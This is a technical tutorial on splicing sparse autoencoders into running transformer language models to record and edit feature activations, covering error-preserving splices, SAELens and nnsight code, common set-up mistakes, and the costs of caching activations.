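# Splicing sparse autoencoder features into a running language model

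## Sparse autoencoders and the places they attach in a transformer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector from inside a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. There the features often match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. A researcher can train an SAE on stored vectors and inspect it without running the model. The researcher can also splice the SAE into the model, which means placing it inside while the model runs, to record the features on a given prompt, change one of them, and see how the next word is affected. Understanding splicing requires knowing what the model computes and in what order.

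### The forward pass

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. It begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. This vector has 512 numbers in the small model Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output.

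The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel; for each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and takes the weighted sum of "value" vectors that it derives from their residual streams. The layer joins the results of all heads end to end, multiplies them by a matrix W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles one token at a time. It maps the residual stream to a hidden layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. Leaving out the normalisation steps, and writing r for the residual stream, a block computes

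```
r_mid  = r + attention(r)
r_next = r_mid + MLP(r_mid)
```

GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has 12 such blocks with 12 heads each. After the last block, a final matrix turns each token's residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An activation here is the vector the model computes at any of these places for one token.

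### From neurons to features

Interpreting a transformer one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small are also polysemantic, with several unrelated roles.

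The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, the overlap between their directions causes little interference, so the network can use the extra directions to represent more concepts. Under this hypothesis, each concept is a direction that spans many neurons, and a single neuron's activation can reflect several concepts.

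An SAE is an attempt to undo this. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x with n numbers into M feature activations, where M is much larger than n, and a decoder, which turns them back:

```
f     = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec
x     = x_hat + error
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x_hat is a weighted sum of decoder directions plus a constant. The error term is whatever the sum misses. The third line holds by definition, and it will matter a good deal later that it does. (Some SAEs subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This changes nothing in principle, since one can fold the subtraction into b_enc after training.)

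In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, and all biases are zero. The activation (1.28, 1.54) then produces feature values of 1.28, 1.54 and 2.00. If the SAE keeps only the largest value, that single feature reconstructs the activation as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), leaving an error term of (0.08, −0.06).

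Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

```
L = ||x − x_hat||² + λ · S(f)
```

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction, S penalises activity among the features, and λ sets the weight of S relative to the squared distance. In the early ReLU SAEs, S is the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty). Training with this penalty must hold the decoder directions at a fixed length, or the SAE could shrink the penalty by making its activations small and its directions long.

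The three common variants differ in how they make f sparse. A ReLU SAE uses the L1 penalty to push most feature activations to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes any value below it and passes larger values through unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trains JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features. The average number of active features per token is the SAE's L0.

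The toy case also shows why the newer variants became popular. With a plain ReLU and no bias, all three features stay on, and the reconstruction overshoots to (2.48, 3.14). A bias of −1.54 on every feature turns off the two unwanted ones but also cuts the wanted one from 2.00 to 0.46. A real encoder has more ways to adjust, but one mechanism still determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly. McDougall and colleagues point out that TopK and JumpReLU separate the two more.

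Bricken and colleagues closely studied one feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. The neuron whose activity correlates best with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. They chose this feature partly because it is easy to check, so it shows that an SAE can learn a feature this specific but may not be typical. In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, between 3 and 21 features are active on an average token, depending on the layer. They inspected small random samples and judged about 80% of the features interpretable.

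This does not show that the model itself computes with these features. The training loss contains only the activation and its reconstruction, not the model's output, so an SAE can reconstruct a vector closely and still drop something small that later layers depend on. But Bricken and colleagues stress that, because training never involved a feature's effects on the output, sensible effects are independent evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the data.

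### Where an SAE attaches

The SAE equations apply to any activation vector in the model, but an SAE trained at one site is of no use at another. Three sites have become standard.

An SAE on the residual stream, usually placed just after a block's MLP has added its output, decomposes everything the model has accumulated for a token up to that point. This is the most popular site for changing behaviour, because all later layers read from the stream. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly used this site in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They note little reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything, which makes some change of basis unavoidable.

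At the MLP output, the SAE decomposes only what one MLP layer adds. (Bricken and colleagues attached theirs slightly earlier, to the hidden neurons.)

At the attention output, most SAEs attach before the final linear map W_O, to the concatenated outputs of the heads. Kissane and colleagues chose this point because each head still has its own section of the vector there, and they expected to find the same features on either side of W_O because it is linear. Before W_O, a feature's decoder direction splits into one slice per head, and the norm of each slice, as a share of the total, indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. After W_O, the heads' contributions are summed and can no longer be separated this way.

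### A test case with a known answer

Checking whether a splice or an edit has had an effect requires a behaviour that is easy to score. The standard choice is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a prompt such as "Once John and Mary reached the park, John handed the ball to" with "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice in the prompt, and the indirect object, Mary, appears once. Researchers generate hundreds of these prompts by swapping names, places and objects, and by putting the indirect object either first or second in the opening clause.

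Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how attention heads in GPT-2 Small do this. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others move this information to the last token of the prompt, where it makes a final group of heads attend less to John and more to Mary. These heads copy the name they attend to. A feature-level account of the task can therefore be compared with this head-level one.

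The score is the logit difference:

```
logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")
```

The logit difference is positive when the model favours the right name. Because softmax divides by the same total for both names, the logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A value of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", and 0 means a tie. An edit that raises or lowers every name's logit equally leaves the difference unchanged. This makes the measure suitable for studying how the model picks between two names, but it also means that the measure doesn't show when an edit has made both names unlikely.

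### From quality check to research tool

Splicing began as a way to evaluate SAEs. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations of their one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. This increased the loss by 21% as much as setting the activations to zero would have, so the SAE's score, now called loss recovered, was 79%. Their largest SAE, with 131,072 features, scored 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of test on layer 2 of Pythia-70M, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 25 to 40. They reported this large drop in performance as a limitation.

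Both groups also intervened on features, using code each had written for its own experiments. Bricken and colleagues set single features to zero or held them at a high value, and Cunningham and colleagues moved feature activations from one IOI prompt to another. In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda released HookedSAETransformer, a model class that lets a researcher attach SAEs to a transformer, run it, and store and alter the feature activations in a few lines of code. They built it for their own IOI work with attention SAEs. It is part of SAELens, an open library for training and analysing SAEs that has since reached version 6, and it builds on TransformerLens, a library that names the places in a forward pass where code can intervene. The SAEs are ordinary PyTorch modules, so they also work with Hugging Face Transformers or nnsight.

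### Open collections in 2026

Few people who splice SAEs train their own. The broadest collection of pretrained SAEs is Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. It has SAEs for all three sites in every layer of both the base and the instruction-tuned models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK SAEs on the residual stream, where k is 50 or 100. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) offers seven SAE variants trained on the same activations so that people can compare them.

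| Collection | Models | Layers | Width (features per SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | 16k, 256k |
| | the same | four per model | also 64k; 1m on the residual stream only |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3.5 2B | all | 32K |
| | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | all | 64K |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | all | 80K |
| | Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | all | 32K, 128K |
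| SAEBench, Neuronpedia | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | one per model | 4k, 16k, 65k |

Older collections remain in use. The first Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B has open SAEs for all 32 layers, in sizes of 32K and 128K features. GPT-2 Small has attention SAEs from Kissane and colleagues, and *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* introduced a set for its residual stream.

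An SAE's width is the number of features it has, and no one has found the right value. When Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model, the 512-feature version had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The 4,096-feature version had three, including one that responded to base64 encoding readable text, and the 16,384-feature version had many more. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* gives 64k or 256k as a default width.

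## Inserting the autoencoder into the forward pass

To splice an SAE into a model, a researcher interrupts the forward pass at one point, runs the SAE on the activation there, and chooses what to pass to the later layers. That choice determines whether the model still behaves as it did before. In libraries, the point is called a hook point, and the function that runs there is called a hook.

### The splice step by step

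1. The model runs as usual up to the hook point, where the hook receives the activation x. There is one vector for each token, and the SAE treats each vector separately.
2. The encoder turns x into feature activations f. A researcher who wants to change a feature does so here.
3. The decoder turns f into the reconstruction x_hat.
4. The hook subtracts the unedited reconstruction from x, which leaves the error term.
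5. The hook returns a vector, and the model continues with that vector in place of x.

When the SAE is inserted on the residual stream, the last step replaces the token's whole running total. At the output of an MLP or attention layer, it replaces only that layer's contribution, and the rest of the stream bypasses the SAE unchanged.

The toy SAE from the previous section can show the arithmetic if it gets some biases. Its decoder directions are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same vectors. The encoder biases are −1, −1 and −3, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activation x = (3, 0.5), the encoder computes

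```
feature 1:   3.0 − 1 =  2.0   →  2
feature 2:   0.5 − 1 = −0.5   →  0
feature 3:   2.2 − 3 = −0.8   →  0
```

where 2.2 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5. So f = (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction is 2 × d1 = (2, 0), and the error term is (3, 0.5) − (2, 0) = (1, 0.5).

### Three ways to attach

| Way of attaching | What the model receives | In the example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | x | (3, 0.5) | seeing which features are active |
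| Replacement splice | x_hat | (2, 0) | testing what the SAE preserves |
| Error-preserving splice | x_hat + error | (3, 0.5) | editing features |

A hook that only reads activations cannot disturb the model, because it returns nothing. A researcher can store x during the forward pass and encode it with the SAE later. The forward pass can also stop early, as it does when SAELens collects activations for training. SAELens stops just after the layer it needs, which avoids computing the later layers. Reading shows which features accompany a behaviour, but it cannot show whether the behaviour depends on them.

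A replacement splice tests the SAE itself. In the example, the later layers receive (2, 0), and if the predictions get worse, the missing (1, 0.5) must be the reason, since nothing else has changed. Researchers use this splice to obtain the loss-recovered scores in the previous section. It is also the right way to test whether features alone suffice for some behaviour, because it leaves out the error term. But it is a poor starting point for edits, because the splice changes the model before anyone edits a feature, sometimes by a lot, as in the test by Cunningham and colleagues.

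Until a feature is edited, the error-preserving splice passes on exactly what it receives. But the model's computation now runs through the features, so a change to one of them reaches the output, while everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place. An experimenter can therefore attribute any change in the output to the edit. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* traces this approach to Sparse Feature Circuits, a method by Marks and colleagues that treats SAE features as part of the model's computational graph and the error term as another node.

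The drawback is that the error term can contain part of the concept under study. In the example, the bias of −1 shrinks feature 1 from 3 to 2, and the missing unit of d1 ends up in the error. Switching feature 1 off therefore leaves (1, 0.5), whose first coordinate is still a third of its original value.

### Why the error must come from the unedited features

Write f for the features that the encoder computed and f′ for the same features after an edit. The two possible definitions of the error give very different results:

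```
error from f:    decode(f′) + x − decode(f)   =  x + W_dec (f′ − f)
error from f′:   decode(f′) + x − decode(f′)  =  x
```

In the first line, the edit only moves x along the decoder directions of the changed features. In the second, the error term cancels the edit exactly, so the model runs as if nobody had intervened. The researcher may then conclude that the feature has no effect.

It is easy to compute the reconstruction error from the edited features by mistake. A line such as `f[:, :, 1000] = 0` overwrites `f`, so an error computed on the next line uses the edited values.

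The mid-2024 source of SAELens avoids this by encoding and decoding x twice. The SAE's `forward` function first does so with the hooks active, so that any edit takes effect. It then repeats the process without hooks and subtracts this clean reconstruction from x. The developers explain in a comment that the first reconstruction already contains the edit, so if they subtracted that one instead, a run with ablated features would still reproduce the input perfectly.

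The same file also contains an example of the failure, in its branch for gated SAEs. This older variant computes whether a feature is on and how strong it is in separate steps. In this branch, the second reconstruction also runs through the feature hook, so an edit there enters both reconstructions and mostly cancels. The developers left a note above the branch to add tests, and their class for training SAEs does not allow gated SAEs to be combined with error terms. Anyone with an old installation can check for the problem by setting a strongly active feature to zero and seeing whether any logit changes.

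The gradient of a score with respect to a feature estimates how much the score would change per unit of that feature, and researchers use it to rank thousands of features at once. Let y be the vector that the splice passes on, and g the gradient of the score with respect to y. Feature i contributes f_i d_i to y, so its gradient should be g · d_i. If the code computes the error term from the same f and lets gradients flow through the error term, the feature also contributes −f_i d_i to y, and its total gradient is zero.

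SAELens computes the error inside `torch.no_grad()`, so PyTorch treats it as a constant and passes no gradient through it. Each feature then gets the correct gradient, g · d_i.

This makes the gradients for everything earlier in the model, including the features of a second SAE at an earlier layer, differ from those of the original model. All values in the forward pass still match, but a gradient can now travel back from y to x only through the decoder and encoder. In the example, the one active feature reads and writes only the first coordinate, so a gradient of (g1, g2) at y reaches x as (g1, 0). Without the SAE, it would be (g1, g2) at x. Gradients for the features at this hook point are unaffected.

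### HookedSAETransformer and SAETransformerBridge

In HookedSAETransformer, attaching an SAE takes one call. The following code, adapted from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, runs a replacement splice and then an error-preserving one:

```python
model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)        # a collection, and one SAE in it

logits = model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])  # replacement, one run

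sae.use_error_term = True
model.add_sae(sae)                                # stays attached
logits = model(tokens)                            # same as the original
model.reset_saes()
```

`use_error_term` defaults to False, so `run_with_saes` drops the error term unless the user asks for it. Safety's *Sae-lens*, a listing of the library's releases, shows that the developers later added the option to the `run_with_...` calls. A `with model.saes(saes=[sae]):` block keeps the SAE attached across several runs, then restores whatever was there before.

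`add_sae` replaces a hook point in the model with the SAE object, and `reset_saes` puts an empty hook point back. The SAE has its own hook points, including one for the features and one for the error. Setting the error to zero at `hook_sae_error` turns an error-preserving splice into a replacement splice, so the same script can run both.

HookedSAETransformer is the most convenient choice for GPT-2 or Gemma 2, since one library handles attaching, recording, editing and removal. Its model coverage is limited because it inherits from HookedTransformer, whose developers had to rebuild every architecture in a common implementation. According to the TransformerLens 3.0 notes, this delayed support for new models and meant that any difference from the Hugging Face version could hide a bug.

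Version 3 keeps the Hugging Face model and adds uniform hook points on top, which TransformerLens does for more than 50 architectures. Many old hook names still work as aliases: TransformerLens gives the example of `blocks.0.hook_q`, which now points to `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`. SAETransformerBridge adds SAE support to this new class:

```python
model = SAETransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-3-4b-it")
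sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)   # here from Gemma Scope 2
logits = model.run_with_saes("Hello, world!", saes=[sae])
```

Splicing Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders into Gemma 3 with SAELens's built-in methods requires the SAETransformerBridge class, because HookedTransformer does not support Gemma 3. SAELens labels the class as beta and recommends HookedSAETransformer wherever both work.

### PyTorch hooks, nnsight and pyvene

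PyTorch can attach a function to any module of a model. If the function returns nothing, the module's output stays as it is; if it returns a value, that value replaces the output. An error-preserving splice for a Hugging Face model needs little more than this:

```python
def splice(module, args, output):
    x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = (x - sae.decode(f)).detach()   # before any edit
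    y = sae.decode(edit(f)) + error
    return (y, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else y

handle = model.model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(splice)
try:
    logits = model(**inputs).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The tuple check is needed because some transformer blocks return the residual stream together with other values. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if the run crashes. *Sparsify Hooks*, by luciaquirke, builds the same precautions into three functions for Sparsify, another SAE library. The first only collects activations, the second performs a replacement splice, and the third does the replacement and also records the reconstruction error at every hook point, which helps identify a bad SAE. Plain hooks suit existing Hugging Face code and models that no interpretability library covers, but the researcher has to write the error term, the edits and the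 clean-up by hand.

With nnsight, the intervention reads like ordinary code inside a `with` block, and there is no hook to register or remove:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    x = model.model.layers[12].output[0]
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = x - sae.decode(f)
    f[:, :, 1000] = 0
    model.model.layers[12].output[0][:] = sae.decode(f) + error
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
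```

This version is probably the easiest to read and check because the operations are written in the order they take effect.

In pyvene, an intervention is an object that the user writes once and assigns to a component of the model:

```python
pv_model = pyvene.IntervenableModel({
    "component": "model.layers[20].output",
    "intervention": sae_intervention}, model=model)
```

*Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024) uses three such objects. One only returns the feature activations. Another adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to x. This is the first formula above with a fixed change in one feature, so it needs neither the encoder nor an error term. The last copies a feature's value from one prompt into a run on another. The user names the feature and the token positions in the call, so pyvene is useful for experiments that compare many pairs of prompts,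 but it is more complex than a single ablation requires.

### Set-up mistakes and their symptoms

SAEs in SAELens accept any tensor of the right width, so passing one the wrong activations usually raises no error. An unedited error-preserving splice doesn't reveal the mistake either, because x_hat + (x − x_hat) equals x for any SAE, even one with random weights. It is still worth comparing the logits with the original model's, since a mismatch beyond rounding indicates a fault in the splice code, but matching logits are not evidence that the SAE fits the model.

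A better check is to compare the number of active features with the published L0. Wu's notebook uses an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and its file name gives an average L0 of 71. On a 14-token prompt, he counts the features with an activation above 1 at each token. After the first token, the counts run from 47 to 93 and average 72. The first token, a special marker for the beginning of the text, has 7,017 such features, and including it would raise the average to 568. Wu's counts and the strongest feature at each token also match the results he lists from Google's tutorial, so he can be fairly sure that he has the right layer and weights.

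One common cause of a mismatch is the way TransformerLens loads models. By default, `from_pretrained` converts the weights into a form that is easier to analyse. This includes centring what each layer writes to the residual stream, so that the coordinates average zero. The processing changes the model's internal activations but not its predictions, so the problem is hard to notice. In the toy example, centring turns (3, 0.5) into (1.25, −1.25), and feature 1 falls from 2 to 0.25. Most SAEs were trained on raw activations, so SAELens recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. If an SAE was trained on processed activations, the model has to be loaded with the same processing.

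Layer numbers can differ by one between libraries. Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings, so the output of block 12, counting from zero, is entry 13. The model card for Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* gives the same mapping, with layer L at `hidden_states[L + 1]`. Since each block only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers have similar activations, and many features will still look sensible when the SAE is attached one layer off. The reconstruction error will likely be somewhat larger and the L0 moderately off. Hooking the block itself avoids having to index into the list, and SAELens stores the Hugging Face name of the hook point with some of its SAEs, as `sae.cfg.metadata.hf_hook_name`.

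Some SAEs expect scaled inputs. During training, SAELens can multiply all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average length is the square root of their dimension. It can also rescale every activation to exactly that length and undo the scaling after decoding. Omitting the scaling can change which features are active as well as how strongly they activate, because the encoder's biases don't grow with the input. If the toy SAE receives (6, 1) instead of (3, 0.5), the features become (5, 0, 1.4), and feature 3 is active when it should be off. The usual sign of missing scaling is an L0 several times too high or too low.

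A single scaling constant can be folded into the SAE's weights after training, and the SAELens trainer has done this automatically since version 3.12.4, according to the changelog that Safety reproduces. Scaling each activation separately has to happen at run time, and the 2024 code has another fault in how it does this. With the error term on, it divides the spliced reconstruction by the scaling factor twice and the clean one not at all, so combining them with x no longer gives x. Comparing logits does catch this kind of fault. In the same code, calling `decode` twice after one `encode` fails for SAEs that scale each activation separately, which would affect the PyTorch and nnsight examples above.

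Using a base model's SAE on the chat model is a less clear-cut mistake, because it sometimes works. Wu took the layer-20 SAE of base Gemma 2 2B and added its time-travel feature to the instruction-tuned version at a strength of 100. Asked whether poodles or doodles are cuter, the model began a normal answer and then described a "Space-travel, time-travel" doodle. This is only one sampled reply, and the method uses only the decoder direction, so it doesn't show that the encoder still works correctly on the chat model's activations or that the reconstruction is still accurate. Fine-tuning may have shifted the activations by different amounts in different contexts, so L0 and reconstruction error are best measured on chat-formatted prompts. Gemma Scope 2 also covers the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, so they don't need a base-model SAE.

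`add_sae` keeps the SAE in the model until someone calls `reset_saes`, so a later "baseline" run may still include a replacement splice. Typically, the original model then seems to have become worse, or splicing seems to make no difference. A similar problem occurs with plain PyTorch hooks in notebooks, where running the same cell twice registers the hook twice and a steering vector is applied twice. An SAE can also fail to attach. If its hook name doesn't exist in the model, the 2024 version of `add_sae` reports this and skips the SAE, and the run continues without it. An output that exactly matches the original model's under a supposed replacement splice is a reason to look for that message.

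Finally, code that writes back a decoded activation can easily omit the error term. The nnsight example in the SAELens guide sets the ten strongest features at each token to zero, decodes the rest, and puts the result into the model without adding the error back. Both the ablation and the missing error then change the output, and the example doesn't separate their effects. In the toy case, the same procedure would turn (3, 0.5) into (2, 0) without removing any feature. Running the code with the number of ablated features set to zero shows how much the missing error alone changes the output. Computing the error before the edit and adding it back, as in the nnsight code above, isolates the effect of the ablation.

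## Recording feature activations

A cache is a dictionary that maps the name of each hook point to the activation the model computed there during one forward pass. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* fills one with `run_with_cache`. The SAELens version, `run_with_cache_with_saes`, also stores the activations inside each attached SAE.

### What the cache contains

The SAE has six hook points of its own. For a 16,384-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, they hold the following:

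| End of the name | Contents | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_sae_input` | x, minus the decoder bias if the SAE subtracts it | 2,304 |
| `hook_sae_acts_pre` | encoder output before the nonlinearity | 16,384 |
| `hook_sae_acts_post` | feature activations f | 16,384 |
| `hook_sae_recons` | reconstruction x_hat | 2,304 |
| `hook_sae_error` | error term, only if `use_error_term` is on | 2,304 |
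| `hook_sae_output` | the vector that later layers receive | 2,304 |

The full name starts with the place where the SAE attaches, so the feature activations of an SAE on the residual stream after block 12 are named `blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post`. This tensor has the shape (batch, position, feature), so entry `[0, 5, 1000]` is the activation of feature 1000 on the sixth token of the first prompt.

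In the mid-2024 version of SAELens, the cache has no entry named just `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, because the SAE has replaced that hook point. `hook_sae_output` holds the original activation x if the error term is on, and the reconstruction if it is off. Subtracting `hook_sae_recons` from `hook_sae_input` doesn't always give the error term, because the decoder bias may already have been subtracted from the input.

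Recording with the error term off is harmless if there is only one SAE, because nothing before its hook point has changed. With SAEs at layers 12 and 20, the second one encodes activations that the first has already altered, so its recorded features no longer match the original model's. Turning on the error term for both SAEs avoids this, as does recording x in an ordinary run and encoding it afterwards.

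### From a prompt to a list of features

Wu uses the prompt "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" with Gemma 2 2B and the layer-20 SAE from the previous section. In SAELens, with the model and SAE loaded, the same reading takes a few lines:

```python
prompt = "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?"
tokens = model.to_tokens(prompt)                  # shape (1, 14)
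sae.use_error_term = True
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])

f = cache["blocks.20.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"]   # (1, 14, 16384)
values, ids = f[0, -1].topk(10)                   # ten strongest, last token
```

A feature that matters for the prompt may be strongest somewhere other than the last token, where researchers often look because the model predicts the next word from there. In Wu's output, feature 10004, which he identifies with time travel, is the strongest feature on "using", "a" and "worm", but feature 3442 is the strongest on the final question mark. Taking each feature's maximum over all positions after the first, with `f[0, 1:].max(0)`, gives a list of feature strengths for the whole prompt.

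Activations of different features are comparable only if their decoder directions have the same length. If the lengths differ, one can multiply each activation by the length of its direction, or call `fold_W_dec_norm()` once after loading, which rescales the weights to do the same thing. The corrected activations measure how strongly each feature is present, but a strongly present feature can still have little effect on the next word.

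Interpreting a feature's index requires examples of text that activates the feature. Neuronpedia, a public browser for SAE features, lets users look up a feature by model, SAE and index. The feature's page shows the texts on which it was most active, with the tokens highlighted, and the output tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most. Users can also search over 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of the written explanations or by running their own text through the model. The second kind of search can replace the code above for a single prompt.

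A feature index identifies a feature only within one SAE. Feature 10004 in an SAE of a different width, or of the same width but trained to a different L0, is an unrelated feature. Running one of the displayed examples locally and comparing the activations is a quick way to check that the SAE and index match. It also helps to compare the activation on one's own prompt with those in the examples, because the top examples can be a poor guide to a weak activation. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, for instance, was more specific to Arabic text at high activations than at low ones. A later section covers whether the written explanation is right.

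### Storage and compute

A full cache is affordable for one prompt but not for a dataset. For Gemma 2 2B, one million tokens, and 32-bit numbers of four bytes each, the sizes are

```
all features:        10^6 × 16,384 × 4 bytes    = 65.5 GB
80 active features:  10^6 × 80 × (4 + 4) bytes  =  0.64 GB
the activation x:    10^6 × 2,304 × 4 bytes     =  9.2 GB
```

The second line stores an index and a value for each active feature. This loses nothing if it keeps every nonzero value, but a fixed limit of 80 per token would drop some. On Wu's prompt, 3 of the 13 tokens after the first, including the last, have more than 80 features with activations above 1. It is safer to let the number of entries per token vary and store the token's position with each entry. This format saves no space for `hook_sae_acts_pre`, because most of its values are nonzero.

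Storing x takes about 14 times as much disk space as storing the sparse record, but a researcher can encode it again with any other SAE for that layer. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes a `CacheActivationsRunner` that writes x to disk. The tool is meant for training data, and its mid-2024 version shuffles the tokens before saving them, so nobody can trace an activation back to its text. That version also underestimates the disk space needed, because by default it leaves out the width of the activations. For the example above, it would print 0.00 GB instead of 9.2 GB.

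The record can be smaller still if only the content of whole documents matters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps only each feature's highest activation in a document, which yields one vector per document. With 16,384 features, each vector takes 65.5 KB, however long the document is. The vectors don't record where in the text each feature was active, but they suffice for comparing large collections of text. In the post-training data of the open model Tulu 3, the method revealed that maths prompts with a special format led to the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the response.

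Two TransformerLens arguments keep the activation cache small. `names_filter` selects the hook points to store, and `stop_at_layer` ends the forward pass early. For an SAE at layer 20, `stop_at_layer=21` runs the model through layer 20 and skips the later blocks.

The SAE adds little computation at this width. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so encoding a token takes 2 × 2,304 × 16,384, or about 75.5 million operations. Decoding takes the same number, for a total of 151 million. The model's own forward pass takes about two operations for each of its 2.6 billion parameters, or 5.2 billion, so the SAE adds roughly 3%. Reading features without splicing them back in needs only the encoder, which adds half as much. The error-preserving splice in the 2024 source code of SAELens encodes and decodes twice, so it adds about 6%.

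The computation and memory an SAE needs grow in proportion to its number of features. An SAE with 1,048,576 features on the same model would need 9.7 billion operations per token, nearly twice as many as the model itself. It would have 4.8 billion weights, which occupy 19 GB in 32-bit numbers.

### Choosing the tokens

The first token usually has to be excluded because its activation is far larger than the others and thousands of features respond to it, as in Wu's example. Any average or maximum that includes this token is mostly determined by it. The SAELens code for L0 therefore starts at position 1. TransformerLens adds a start marker to every text by default. If the text already has one, as text from a chat template often does, there may be two, and removing position 0 leaves the second in the data.

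Padding causes a similar problem. To process prompts of unequal length together, the tokenizer fills the short ones with dummy tokens, and the SAE computes features for these too. If the padding is on the right, `f[:, -1]` is the last real token of the longest prompt and a dummy token for all the others. If it is on the left, the last position is right for every prompt, but position 0 may be a dummy and the start marker further in. The tokenizer's attention mask, which is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding, handles both cases:

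```python
keep = attention_mask.bool()
first = keep.int().argmax(dim=1)                  # first real token per prompt
keep[torch.arange(len(keep)), first] = False
features = f[keep]                                # (remaining tokens, 16384)
```

Filtering by token ID is riskier, since GPT-2's tokenizer has a single marker that often serves as both start token and padding.

### Generated text and the key-value cache

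A model processes all tokens of a prompt in one forward pass, then runs once more for each token it generates, so a hook receives one tensor covering the whole prompt and then a single-position tensor from each later pass. Code that stores the activation under a fixed name, such as `activations["layer_12"] = x`, overwrites it on every pass. Appending each tensor to a list keeps them all.

It is usually simpler to let the model finish generating and then run the whole text through it again in one pass. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its features are the same as they were during generation, apart from rounding. If any edits were active during generation, the second pass has to repeat them at the same tokens. The model generates each token from the position before it, so the features that were active when it generated "Paris" are recorded at the token before "Paris".

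The key-value cache is another reason to prefer a replay. During generation, the model stores a key and a value vector for each token in every attention head to avoid recomputing the earlier text at every step. The key determines how much weight later tokens give the value. Suppose a hook holds a feature at a high activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B while the model processes the prompt, and the researcher removes the hook before generation starts. Blocks 21 to 25 have already computed the prompt's keys and values from the edited stream, and every new token attends to them. Features recorded after these blocks therefore still reflect the edit, even though the hook is gone.

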